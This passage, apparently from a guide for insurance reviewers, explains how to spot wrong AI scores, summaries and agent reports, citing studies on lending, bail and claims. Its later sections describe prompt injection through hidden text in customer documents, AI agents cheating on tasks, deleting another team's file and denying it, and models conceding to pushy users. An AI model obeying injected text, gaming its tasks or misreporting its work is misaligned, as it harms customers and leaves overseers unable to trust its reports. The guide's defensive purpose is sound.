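The researchers randomly gave participants one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, without explaining how it used them. The other three showed the factors it had used and how important each one was. One of these added details of the data, and another added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of participants who correctly challenged each wrong decision under three of the explanations.

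| What was wrong | All available data listed | Factors, importance and data details | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Failure to consider relevant factors | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Listing all the data made participants slightly less likely to spot the wrong input, by about two percentage points at most. But it raised the share who challenged flawed logic by 6 to 20 points compared with the other explanations. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, not whether it makes sense. Participants who saw the logic were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76–78%, against 72%), although they were less accurate overall.

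Underwriters know more than these participants did about the decisions they review, and they would not normally find that three out of five are wrong. The experiment also included no wrong approvals. Even so, it suggests that reviewers could make a habit of reading the reasons and then checking the file for important facts missing from them.

Explanations also help only if staff look at them. In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could have revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. This avoidance weakened when the experimenters presented the explanations as purely financial. An underwriter with a profit target might avoid explanations for a similar reason.

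### Unusual cases

A score is less reliable when the model's training data contains few similar cases. For example, someone who has given a kidney to a relative may have blood test results that resemble early kidney disease. An underwriting model trained on many kidney patients but very few donors will probably score this applicant as if they had the disease. Staff cannot tell from the score alone how many similar cases the model was trained on.

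In motor insurance, an unusual case might be an electric van that went on sale this year. The image model was trained on repair bills for older vehicles, so its estimate may leave out a battery inspection. Other possible signs are an extreme age or sum insured, a new product, or a region where the insurer has only recently started selling.

The reviewer can ask the team that runs the model roughly how many similar cases it was trained on. If there were hardly any, the score deserves less weight, but this does not show whether it is too high or too low. The reviewer needs other evidence for that, such as a specialist's opinion. Lu argued in an interview with the W. P. Carey School of Business that people are good at making decisions in uncommon and novel situations. But an underwriter who has never seen a kidney donor's results may do no better than the model.

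### Unexplained jumps

The last check on a single case is to compare its score with its earlier scores. Suppose a claim scores 0.12 on Monday and 0.66 on Wednesday, and the only new document is a routine email from the repairer. The reviewer compares the two sets of inputs and finds that an agent has replaced the date the customer first bought the policy with the date of its latest renewal, so a customer of nine years appears to have joined two weeks ago.

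If the inputs are the same, the model may have changed, and the reviewer should ask whether anyone installed a new version between the two dates. A language model may also have extracted a different figure when it read the same document again.

Some jumps are legitimate because a small change can move an applicant across a model's cut-off. For example, an applicant who turns 50 between two quotations may get a noticeably different result. A score or other output that stays the same after important news arrives can also be a warning, because it is probably out of date, like the draft letter in the motor claim with the bent frame.

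### Whether staff notice wrong scores

These checks depend on experienced people being able to tell a good score from a bad one, and an older study of child welfare suggests that they sometimes can. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

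A technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the model calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the model's introduction.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The results largely supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where dismissing a report needed approval. They investigated 66% of all reports in that group, and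 57% of those that the fault had wrongly placed there.

The workers may not have known that any particular score was wrong. But they could hear the call and open the original records, which still contained the correct history, and they had learned the job before the model existed. It is unclear whether new staff who had always worked with a score, or a claims manager who saw only a summary, would do as well.

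De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that workers might have detected the fault itself if the screen had displayed the inputs. Many workers seem to have made sensible decisions about individual families without realising that the errors had a common cause, which someone can find only by looking at many cases together.

### Signs across many cases

The simplest sign is a change in the share of cases that the system refers or refuses. Suppose a claims office handles 2,000 claims a month, and the fraud model usually flags 6.5% of them, or 130. Some variation is normal, and a rough range for it is

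130 ± 2 × √(2,000 × 0.065 × 0.935) ≈ 130 ± 22.

A month with 145 flags is therefore unremarkable, but a month with 190 needs an explanation. Fraud may have increased, an advertising campaign may have brought in many new policies, someone may have lowered the threshold, or a data feed may have failed. A fall to 70 also needs an explanation, although it's easy to mistake for good news. The formula assumes that claims are independent, which they aren't after a hailstorm.

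An overall rate can also stay stable while the cases behind it change a lot. In Allegheny County, workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using the model, but the mix of reports they investigated changed. Breaking rates down by product, region and sales channel can reveal such changes.

Complaints that cluster in one group or region are another sign. Staff should divide the number of complaints by the number of decisions, because a large region will produce more complaints even if nothing is wrong. If 300 refusals in one postcode area lead to 12 complaints (4%), and 2,000 refusals elsewhere lead to 20 (1%), someone should read the 12 files. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the decisions are right, since some customers do not know they can complain or do not expect it to help.

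Reviewers usually do not have the data needed to compare ethnic or income groups, and they should not collect it informally. A team with proper access can make these comparisons. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared investigation rates by race and neighbourhood poverty and found that the model had neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities.

Finally, a larger share of appeals may succeed. If 10 of 50 appeals succeed in spring and 21 of 60 in summer, the reversal rate has risen from 20% to 35%. With so few appeals, this could be chance, so reading the 21 files is more useful than debating the rate. If eight of them involve the same misread form, the reviewers have found a fault that probably also affected customers who never appealed.

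### Drift after a sudden shock

All of these rates can also change because the world has changed while the model has stayed the same. The resulting loss of accuracy is called drift. It can happen almost overnight or gradually, as when manufacturers fit more sensors into bumpers and a model trained on older repair bills underestimates repair costs by a little more each year.

Khoei studied the effect of a sudden change, the start of the pandemic, on the American car loan market. At the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the probability that a system rather than a person approved a loan jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a cut-off are otherwise much alike, so comparing them is fairly close to a random experiment. Khoei made this comparison using 179,968 loans from 2018 to 2022.

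Before the pandemic, defaults near the cut-offs did not differ significantly between automated and human underwriting. For loans made after the pandemic began, automated underwriting raised the probability of default by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

These estimates look large, since only 0.3%, 1.4% and 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within those periods. Crossing a cut-off changed the probability of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points on average, so the statistical method scales up a small difference among all the loans to estimate the effect on the few whose underwriting changed. The direction is therefore more reliable than the exact size. A broader comparison found smaller increases in default rates of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 points over the same periods at fully automated lenders, relative to lenders that used both methods.

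Khoei found no meaningful change in the borrowers that could explain the gap. But compared with the automated systems, human underwriters were approving smaller and shorter loans than before. Khoei infers that the underwriters realised that government support had inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. This is plausible, but loan records show only what the underwriters did, not why. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data.

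These underwriters made their own decisions rather than reviewing a model's score, so the study cannot show that reviewers who saw an outdated recommendation would have adapted as well as they did. Lenders also could not simply switch to human underwriters. Those that used both methods reduced the automated share by only 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff.

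The study also shows why a reviewer should not wait for outcome data. Defaults took one to three years to appear, but anyone can ask when the model's training data ends and what has happened since. If the data ends in December and a shortage of car parts begins in March, repair estimates will probably be too low until someone retrains or adjusts the model. A flood, a new type of scam or a change in the law could cause similar problems.

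### Checklist for scores

| When | Check | Failure signal |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Compare the main inputs with the original documents, starting with dates, zeros and extracted figures | An input is false, blank or older than the latest document |
| Every case | Look for relevant facts that the model did not receive, and call the customer if necessary | A fact that could change the decision is not among the model's fields |
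| Every case | Compare the stated reasons with the file and with each other | A reason conflicts with the file, or two reasons cannot both be true |
| Every case | Ask whether the insurer has handled many similar cases | The product, vehicle, medical history or sum insured is rare or new |
| Every case with an earlier score | Compare the two scores and their inputs | The score jumped without a new fact, or stayed the same after important news |
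| Every month | Compare referral and refusal rates with earlier months, by product and region | A rate moved further than chance would explain |
| Every month | Divide complaints by decisions for each region or group | One region or group has a much higher rate |
| Every month | Read the decisions reversed on appeal | The reversal rate rose, or several files share a cause |
| After a shock | Ask when the model's training data ends | The data ends before the change |

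## Signs that a summary or draft written by a language model is wrong

A paragraph of text is harder to check than a score, whose inputs a reviewer can compare with the file. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and it produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that invented content appears in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so readers can mistake fluency for reliability. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a summary that leaves out a policy's exclusion reads as smoothly as a summary of a policy without one.

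A manager might double-check a trainee's note if it is hesitant or clumsily phrased, but the absence of these signs in a language model's text is little evidence that the text is correct. The reviewer has to compare it with the file, and it helps to know which errors to look for.

### Invented facts and sources

Invented content is usually called "hallucination". Insurance Post's *Building trust in AI, one claims decision at a time* gives an example from Nicola Chapman, global head of claims at the insurance firm Rokstone. During early tests on claims documents, a generative AI system confidently cited an email as the source of a date of loss, but Chapman's team found that the email had never existed. Chapman said the system would need a "99.9% test rate" before Rokstone could consider using it daily.

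This brief anecdote comes from an article paid for by Shift Technology, which sells AI to insurers, and it doesn't name the system or give the correct date. But it shows why a citation alone is not evidence. The date of loss can determine whether the policy was in force, and a handler would probably have questioned a date with no source.

Invented details can look routine. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested a system that credited a property with a monitored alarm that the application didn't mention. It also cited underwriting guidelines that did not exist. An underwriter might accept the alarm without checking, because many commercial properties have one.

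### Real sources that do not support the claim

Sometimes the text cites a real source but misrepresents what it says. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), one AI explanation discussed the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim. The full sentence in the source began with "No" and denied that a professor had said this.

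A summary of an insurance file might state "no history of chest pain (page 14)" when page 14 reads "no chest pain today". The cited page exists and the wording is similar, but the summary turns a note about one visit into a claim about the patient's whole medical history. Reviewers should be suspicious of a summary that is firmer than medical or legal writing usually is, because it may have dropped qualifications such as "possible", "according to the patient" and "at this visit".

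### Omissions

Medical records contain many facts that are not written in sentences, and a summary can miss them. Lomond (2026), in *After the Rush to Build*, describes a form with a circled pain score of 7 and a tick beside "modified duties", which a general-purpose model might summarise as "patient reports ongoing pain". The summary is true, but it doesn't tell the claims adjuster how severe the pain was or that the patient could do some work. Lomond also warns that a model that runs out of room for a long file may summarise what it has and continue from that summary, so a new adjuster six months into a claim could be reading a summary of a summary. The article was sponsored by SiftMed, which sells software for reading medical records and so has a reason to stress the weaknesses of general-purpose models.

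Omissions can also hide a contradiction. In one of Roy and Singh's cases, a restaurant stated on its application that it did not serve alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. On its first pass, the system missed the conflict and recommended cover at the standard restaurant rate.

Some omissions leave indirect signs. The summary may draw on only six of the file's nine documents, or skip from March to August. It may also use a vague phrase, such as "some previous claims", where the original would normally have a number. An ambiguous request can also cause omissions. Lomond notes that "summarize the file" can mean a chronology, an overview or a list of facts to flag, and a good overview might reasonably leave out something that a list of facts would include.

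### The wrong policy version

Many systems that answer questions about policies search stored documents and then give the model the passages that seem relevant. Richardson and colleagues warn that this search can return outdated passages, and that a model may misattribute facts even when it has the right passages.

Suppose a home policy renews on 1 March, and the new wording raises the excess for water damage from £250 to £750. A pipe bursts on 20 February and the customer reports it on 5 March. The assistant searches the current wording and answers "£750", with an accurate quotation and a correct page number. The customer would lose £500 if nobody noticed. A handler who opened the cited page would find the mistake only by comparing the edition date with the date of loss. The same can happen with an endorsement, a separate document that changes the standard wording for one customer.

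### Agreement with the user

A language model may also agree with whatever the user seems to believe, a tendency known as sycophancy. If a claims manager asks "this roof damage is just wear and tear, isn't it?", the model may give a well-argued yes, but it may argue equally well for storm damage if a colleague suggests that instead.

*Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested four commercial systems and three versions of a smaller open model on 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. Another language model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. All seven gave up correct positions more often as the conversation went on. Where Huang could read a model's intermediate reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded the point. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated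 with models giving in.

Although these were not insurance questions, a manager who argues with an assistant for ten minutes until it agrees has learned very little about the claim.

### Current error rates

The most relevant measurements come from two tests of underwriting. In November and December 2025, Roy and Singh tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 commercial insurance cases that experienced underwriters had already decided. They ran the system with and without a second pass, in which the same model acted as a sceptical reviewer, checked every stated fact against the submission and returned its objections for one revision. The other test, by Richardson and colleagues and described earlier, compared GPT-5.2 on its own with an agent that had separate checking steps.

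| Error | Test | Single pass | With extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains unsupported content | Roy and Singh | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Output lacks a key risk factor | Roy and Singh | 35% | 12% |
| System misses a planted contradiction (30 cases) | Roy and Singh | 57% | 10% |
| Wrong decision, all applications | Richardson and colleagues | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| Wrong decision where the system must combine several facts | Richardson and colleagues | 29.9% | 22.0% |

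In Roy and Singh's test, missing risk factors were about three times as common as unsupported content, both before and after the second pass, so a reviewer who verifies only what the summary contains is checking for the less common problem. After the second pass, the remaining unsupported details were all minor, but about one case in eight was still missing a risk factor.

These rates, too, may not apply to a particular insurer. Roy and Singh describe their results as an upper limit on real performance, but both models are now about a year old. Neither test covers summaries of long medical reports or claims files. Lomond adds that developers now release new models within weeks of each other, so an insurer that switches models needs to test again on its own files. Error rates from 2023 or 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

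### A checking procedure

The following steps use an invented home insurance claim for £8,200. The summary states that a pipe joint failed suddenly on 14 January, cites page 6 of the plumber's report, and concludes that the policy covers the damage.

1. Open the cited page and read the sentences around the quotation. Page 6 does describe "sudden failure of the joint", but the next line mentions staining that suggests months of slow leakage. This step catches invented sources and misleading quotations. It misses anything the summary left out from other pages, and it cannot show that the plumber was right.

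2. Check the facts that decide the case against the original documents, whether or not the summary cites them. These are usually dates, sums, limits and exclusions. Here, the handler finds the policy edition in force on 14 January and reads its exclusion for gradual leaks. This catches misread figures and the wrong policy version. It works only if the handler knows which facts are decisive, so a new employee may need a list for each type of claim.

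3. Search the file for what the summary leaves out. The handler ticks off each document that the summary used, then searches the rest for words such as "months", "previous", "unoccupied" and "excluded". This is the main defence against omissions. But a word search misses synonyms, and it may not work on handwriting, ticked boxes or poor scans, which the handler has to look at directly.

4. Ask again in neutral words, in a new conversation. "The leak was sudden, wasn't it?" invites agreement. A better question is "How long had the joint been leaking? Quote the passages that support each possibility." This can reveal that the first answer merely followed the user's suggestion. It does not help if the model cannot read the relevant page.

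5. Compare the answers with each other and with the file. If they conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the original document has to settle the matter. If they agree, they may share the same mistake.

Getting the same answer from a second attempt is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain a wrong date, and a second attempt repeats the same wrong date in 7 of those 10 cases. If the second attempt also gets the other 90 right, the two answers agree in 97 cases, of which 7 are wrong. A date that appears in both attempts therefore has about a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

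Roy and Singh's second pass was much more useful than simple repetition because it was instructed to look for faults. But neither pass fully identified that a daycare on one business's premises triggered a special underwriting rule. A label such as "AI-verified" on a summary may mean only that the same model has read the file twice.

Reviewers will not have time to do all of this for every case. Roy and Singh put review and adjustment at 5–10 minutes per case with AI, compared with about two hours for the whole job by hand. That is probably enough for the first two steps but not for a thorough search of a long file. It makes sense to save the third step for cases, such as refusals, where an omission would be expensive for the insurer or harmful to the customer.

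### Whether showing the evidence helps

The first step takes less effort if the source appears beside the answer, and an experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that people will then read it. They recruited 208 people online, without selecting for expertise, and showed each person eight claims with true-or-false verdicts from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

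About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues report that only about 7–28% of people clicked in earlier studies that offered links to outside websites. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, but one click on the same screen is less work than visiting another site.

Participants accepted the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent. The experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because every group had access to them. Of the participants who received a written explanation, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who received only the verdict and a certainty score. Those who received an explanation did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

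Two other findings seem relevant to insurance files. People who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less, so the staff who trust a summary most may be the least likely to check it. Some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign of reliability, even though the researchers had removed the source names. An exact figure in a summary, such as £8,214.60, could have a similar effect. Trials that gave doctors wrong advice from a language model are closer to professional work.

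### Submissions designed to mislead

An accurate summary can still mislead if the source document is forged. Customers and fraudsters can use AI to fabricate invoices, medical letters and photographs, and a model that summarises them may repeat the false details. A claims handler may notice that the figures on an invoice do not add up, that letters from two doctors share whole sentences, or that the damage changes shape between photographs. The same photograph may also appear in another claim.

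None of these signs proves fraud, since honest repairers also make arithmetic mistakes, and a flawless document may still be fake, especially as image generators improve. The handler can more safely seek confirmation outside the submission, by telephoning the repairer on a number from an independent source or asking an assessor to inspect the car.

A document may also contain text intended to steer the system that reads it, a technique known as prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the customer's document together as text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Such text might be too small or too pale for a person to see. Possible signs include:

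- a sentence that addresses a computer system instead of a human reader
- words that appear only when someone selects the text or copies it elsewhere
- a summary that recommends payment when the user asked only for the facts
- a summary that ignores an obviously important document.

A handler who suspects that someone has manipulated the system through text in the file should stop using the summary, read the originals, keep the file unchanged and tell the fraud or security team. Asking the same system to check for manipulation is unreliable, because it would have to process the same text again.

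Roy and Singh tried to manipulate their system through the text of 15 submissions, and none of the attempts worked. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes much larger competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 competition, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. These figures are not specific to text hidden in documents, but they suggest that the choice of model matters and that no system is completely safe.

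### Reports from agents

An AI agent that requests medical records or books repairs usually finishes with a report of what it did. That report is also generated text, so a plausible statement such as "records requested, reminder sent, file updated" may be false.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

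OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were not insurance tasks, so the rates do not predict how often a claims agent would cheat, but they do give staff a good reason to ask which model their agent uses. An insurance equivalent might be an agent that has to reduce the number of open claims and closes those still waiting for documents. The report could then accurately state that the agent had met its target.

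Asking the agent whether it did the work is not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cyber security tasks in July 2026, and that most would not admit it when asked.

The reviewer should check the result against a source independent of the agent's report, such as the bank record for a payment or the garage's confirmation for a repair booking. The evidence also has to match the claim. An email in the sent folder shows that the agent wrote to the surgery, but only a reply or the medical report itself shows that the request arrived.

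## When overriding helps and when it makes decisions worse

A reviewer who overrides the system at every failure signal can easily make more mistakes than the system would have made alone. Whether an override helps depends on how good the system is, what information the reviewer has that the system lacks, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most of the evidence comes from lending and the courts, as there is little comparable research on insurance.

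### Evidence against free overriding

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car-loan lender that randomly assigned each application to an automated system or a human underwriter. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the loans handled by underwriters. Because assignment was random, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain these results.

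Both percentages are relative. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit of 26.4% on the human-underwritten loans. The automated loans had a profit 2.7 percentage points higher and a probability of default 1.6 points lower. Many of the 140,000 loans, which came from about 2 million applications, were still running, so the researchers had to estimate how those would end. Among the roughly 19,000 loans that needed no estimate, the profit gap was almost as large, at 2.5 points.

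Human underwriters and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse on complex and risky loans, where many would expect experience to help most. They also did badly when they had a reason to bend the rules. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters had to bid against other lenders for loans, and they approved many risky borrowers just below that limit. Among these loans, the automated ones were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years.

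This experiment is only indirect evidence about overriding, because the underwriters made their own decisions without reviewing a recommendation. It also took place in fairly normal times, and Khoei found that automated car loans did worse than those made by people once the pandemic had made the models' data misleading.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

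Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. Comparing judges only by how many of the people they released got into trouble would be unfair, because some judges prefer to release more people than others do.

The judge will have detained some of those 80, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

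In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although this figure is quite uncertain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

These judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing and asked the defendant no questions. Hearings typically lasted less than five minutes. A claims manager who calls the customer and the repairer may do better.

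### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did not override it less often than the other judges, and they were not significantly more experienced. Both groups used the facts that the algorithm already had in much the same way. Previous work in law enforcement was the only background characteristic associated with performance, and judges who had it tended to do worse.

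The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race. Court records showed that the weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. The weaker judges were also more lenient than the better ones when an official had noted an aggravating factor, which was a good predictor.

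The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Better judges did not change their behaviour significantly. An underwriter who hears about a disastrous restaurant fire on Monday and declines two sound restaurants on Tuesday makes the same mistake.

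Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are imprecise. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half. The main implication for employers is that they can learn little about the quality of overrides by counting them. Other settings may differ. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who more often overrode test-based recommendations ended up with worse employees.

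### Where overriding has added value

Small-business lending is a more promising setting for human judgment, because much of what matters about a small firm is never recorded in a database. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended an amount, interest rate and length for each loan, and an officer spoke to the borrower online for about half an hour before deciding.

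The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, a modest success for the officers. But measured loan by loan, their average contribution was only about 0.2% of the amount lent, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

An officer's contribution was higher by nearly 0.5% of the amount lent when the officer's notes contained soft information, such as a family's willingness to support repayment. An explanation of a lawsuit or an odd cash flow had a similar effect. Officers contributed less when they came from the same place as the borrower, had fewer approvals than their colleagues, or worked at the busiest hours or around holidays.

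These results are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide. In slides discussing Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu of Boston College points out that nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that the same borrowers would have defaulted either way. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because of the larger debt, the calculation assigns the same default to the AI's smaller loan, which hides much of the damage from the override. Liu also notes that the data excludes applications that officers rejected, so the benefit of soft information may be overstated.

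*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used an AI model to set each customer's credit limit. Half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information. Over the next three months, these suppliers' customers paid more promptly and had better credit scores, on average, than the other suppliers' customers.

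The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. For all other customers, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, though they also won more orders. The trial lasted only three months, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores.

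Discretion helped suppliers assess obscure companies, but car loan underwriters did worst on difficult applicants. This is probably because the suppliers traded with their customers regularly and knew things about them, whereas the underwriters mostly had the same file as the machine. A difficult case is therefore a reason to override only if the reviewer also has information that the model lacks.

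Overriding can also make no difference to the quality of decisions. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave bankers at a German savings bank the final say over investment advice from an AI model. The bankers changed the advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall. Customers were more likely to follow it than pure AI advice, apparently because a banker's involvement reassured them, not because they thought the advice was better. An insurer should therefore not treat customers' confidence in human review as evidence that the review works.

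### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for an override. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, even if it is usually more accurate than they are.

The broken leg is a good reason for an override because the fact is well established, the formula does not include it, and it would keep almost anyone at home. Similarly, an insurance system might recommend refusing a claim because the policy lapsed on 1 May, even though a bank record shows that the insurer received the premium on 28 April and credited it to the wrong account.

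Most supposed broken legs are much weaker than this. In a 1989 review of research on clinical judgment, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. There are several likely reasons:

- Almost every file contains something unusual, and a reviewer who looks for a reason to make an exception will usually find one.
- The model may already take account of the fact indirectly. An underwriter who adds a loading because a driver lives on a busy road may be counting the risk twice if the postcode has already raised the premium.
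- Reviewers rarely learn that an override was wrong. An underwriter who declines a good applicant never sees the years without a claim.

It helps to ask whether the fact would change the right decision for most people in the same position. A premium in the wrong account would change it, but a customer's nervous voice would not, because many honest people are nervous when they call an insurer about a claim.

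Algorithm aversion can lead people to override a recommendation without any particular fact to support the change, simply because they trust themselves more. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Yang and colleagues list other causes from earlier research, including high stakes and the feeling that the system threatens one's authority.

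One loan officer told Chen and colleagues that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". The researchers could not measure this attitude directly, so they looked for behaviour that might reflect it. When officers asked for documents the AI had already processed, their contribution was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The reduction was about 1.5% when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, which makes a case more complex and gives the AI a greater advantage.

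Neither measure is very convincing, since an officer might ask for a document because a figure looks wrong, which would be good practice. A more reasonable reading is that people add little by reassessing data the model has already used, which is a different task from checking whether that data is accurate.

The limited evidence from insurance points to the opposite problem. For a master's thesis, *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, Larzelere (2021) surveyed 46 underwriters and found that they often accepted a model's result when they disagreed with it, which left them frustrated. The sample was small and not random, and the survey could not show who was right, so accepting the model's result may have made some decisions better and others worse.

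### A decision rule

A reviewer who has found a possible error needs to decide how sure to be before overriding. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *A* the loss if a wrong recommendation stands, and *B* the loss if the reviewer overturns a right one. On average, accepting the recommendation costs *p* × *A* and overriding it costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Overriding is therefore better when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

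*p* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

Suppose a system recommends refusing a £3,000 claim for water damage. If the refusal is right and the reviewer overturns it, the insurer pays £3,000 that it did not owe, so *B* is £3,000. If the refusal is wrong and stands, the customer goes without the £3,000. The insurer adds £6,000 for further damage to the unrepaired home, distress and the cost of a possible dispute, so *A* is £9,000. The cut-off is 3,000 ÷ 12,000, or 25%.

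A reviewer should sometimes override a recommendation that is probably right. For example, if a recommended refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, the reviewer should still override it when a wrong refusal is three times as harmful as a wrong payment. If the two were equally harmful, the reviewer should override only when the chance of error was above 50%.

The chance that a recommendation is wrong depends on how often the system is wrong in general and on what the reviewer has found. Suppose that 5% of the recommendations to refuse are wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. Suppose also that a stated reason conflicts with an original document in 40% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones, while the customer sounds sincere on the phone in 40% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

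| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | Chance that the recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| A reason conflicts with a document | 20 | 38 | 20 ÷ 58 ≈ 34% |
| The customer sounds sincere | 20 | 190 | 20 ÷ 210 ≈ 10% |

The conflict with a document raises the chance of error above 25%, so the reviewer should override, but the sincere voice does not raise it that far. Both signals are equally common among wrong recommendations, so the difference comes entirely from how often they appear when the system is right. With these figures, a signal justifies an override by itself only if it is at least 6.3 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones.

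Several weaker signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they have separate causes. For example, a wrong accident date may produce both a strange reporting delay and a sudden jump in the score, so the reviewer should count these as one signal.

How often a system's recommendations are wrong to begin with matters as much as any failure signal in a particular case. If an insurer treated every flag in the earlier fraud example as a recommendation to refuse, each would have about a 75% chance of being wrong before anyone opened the file, and the rule would favour overriding nearly all of them.

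### Getting more information

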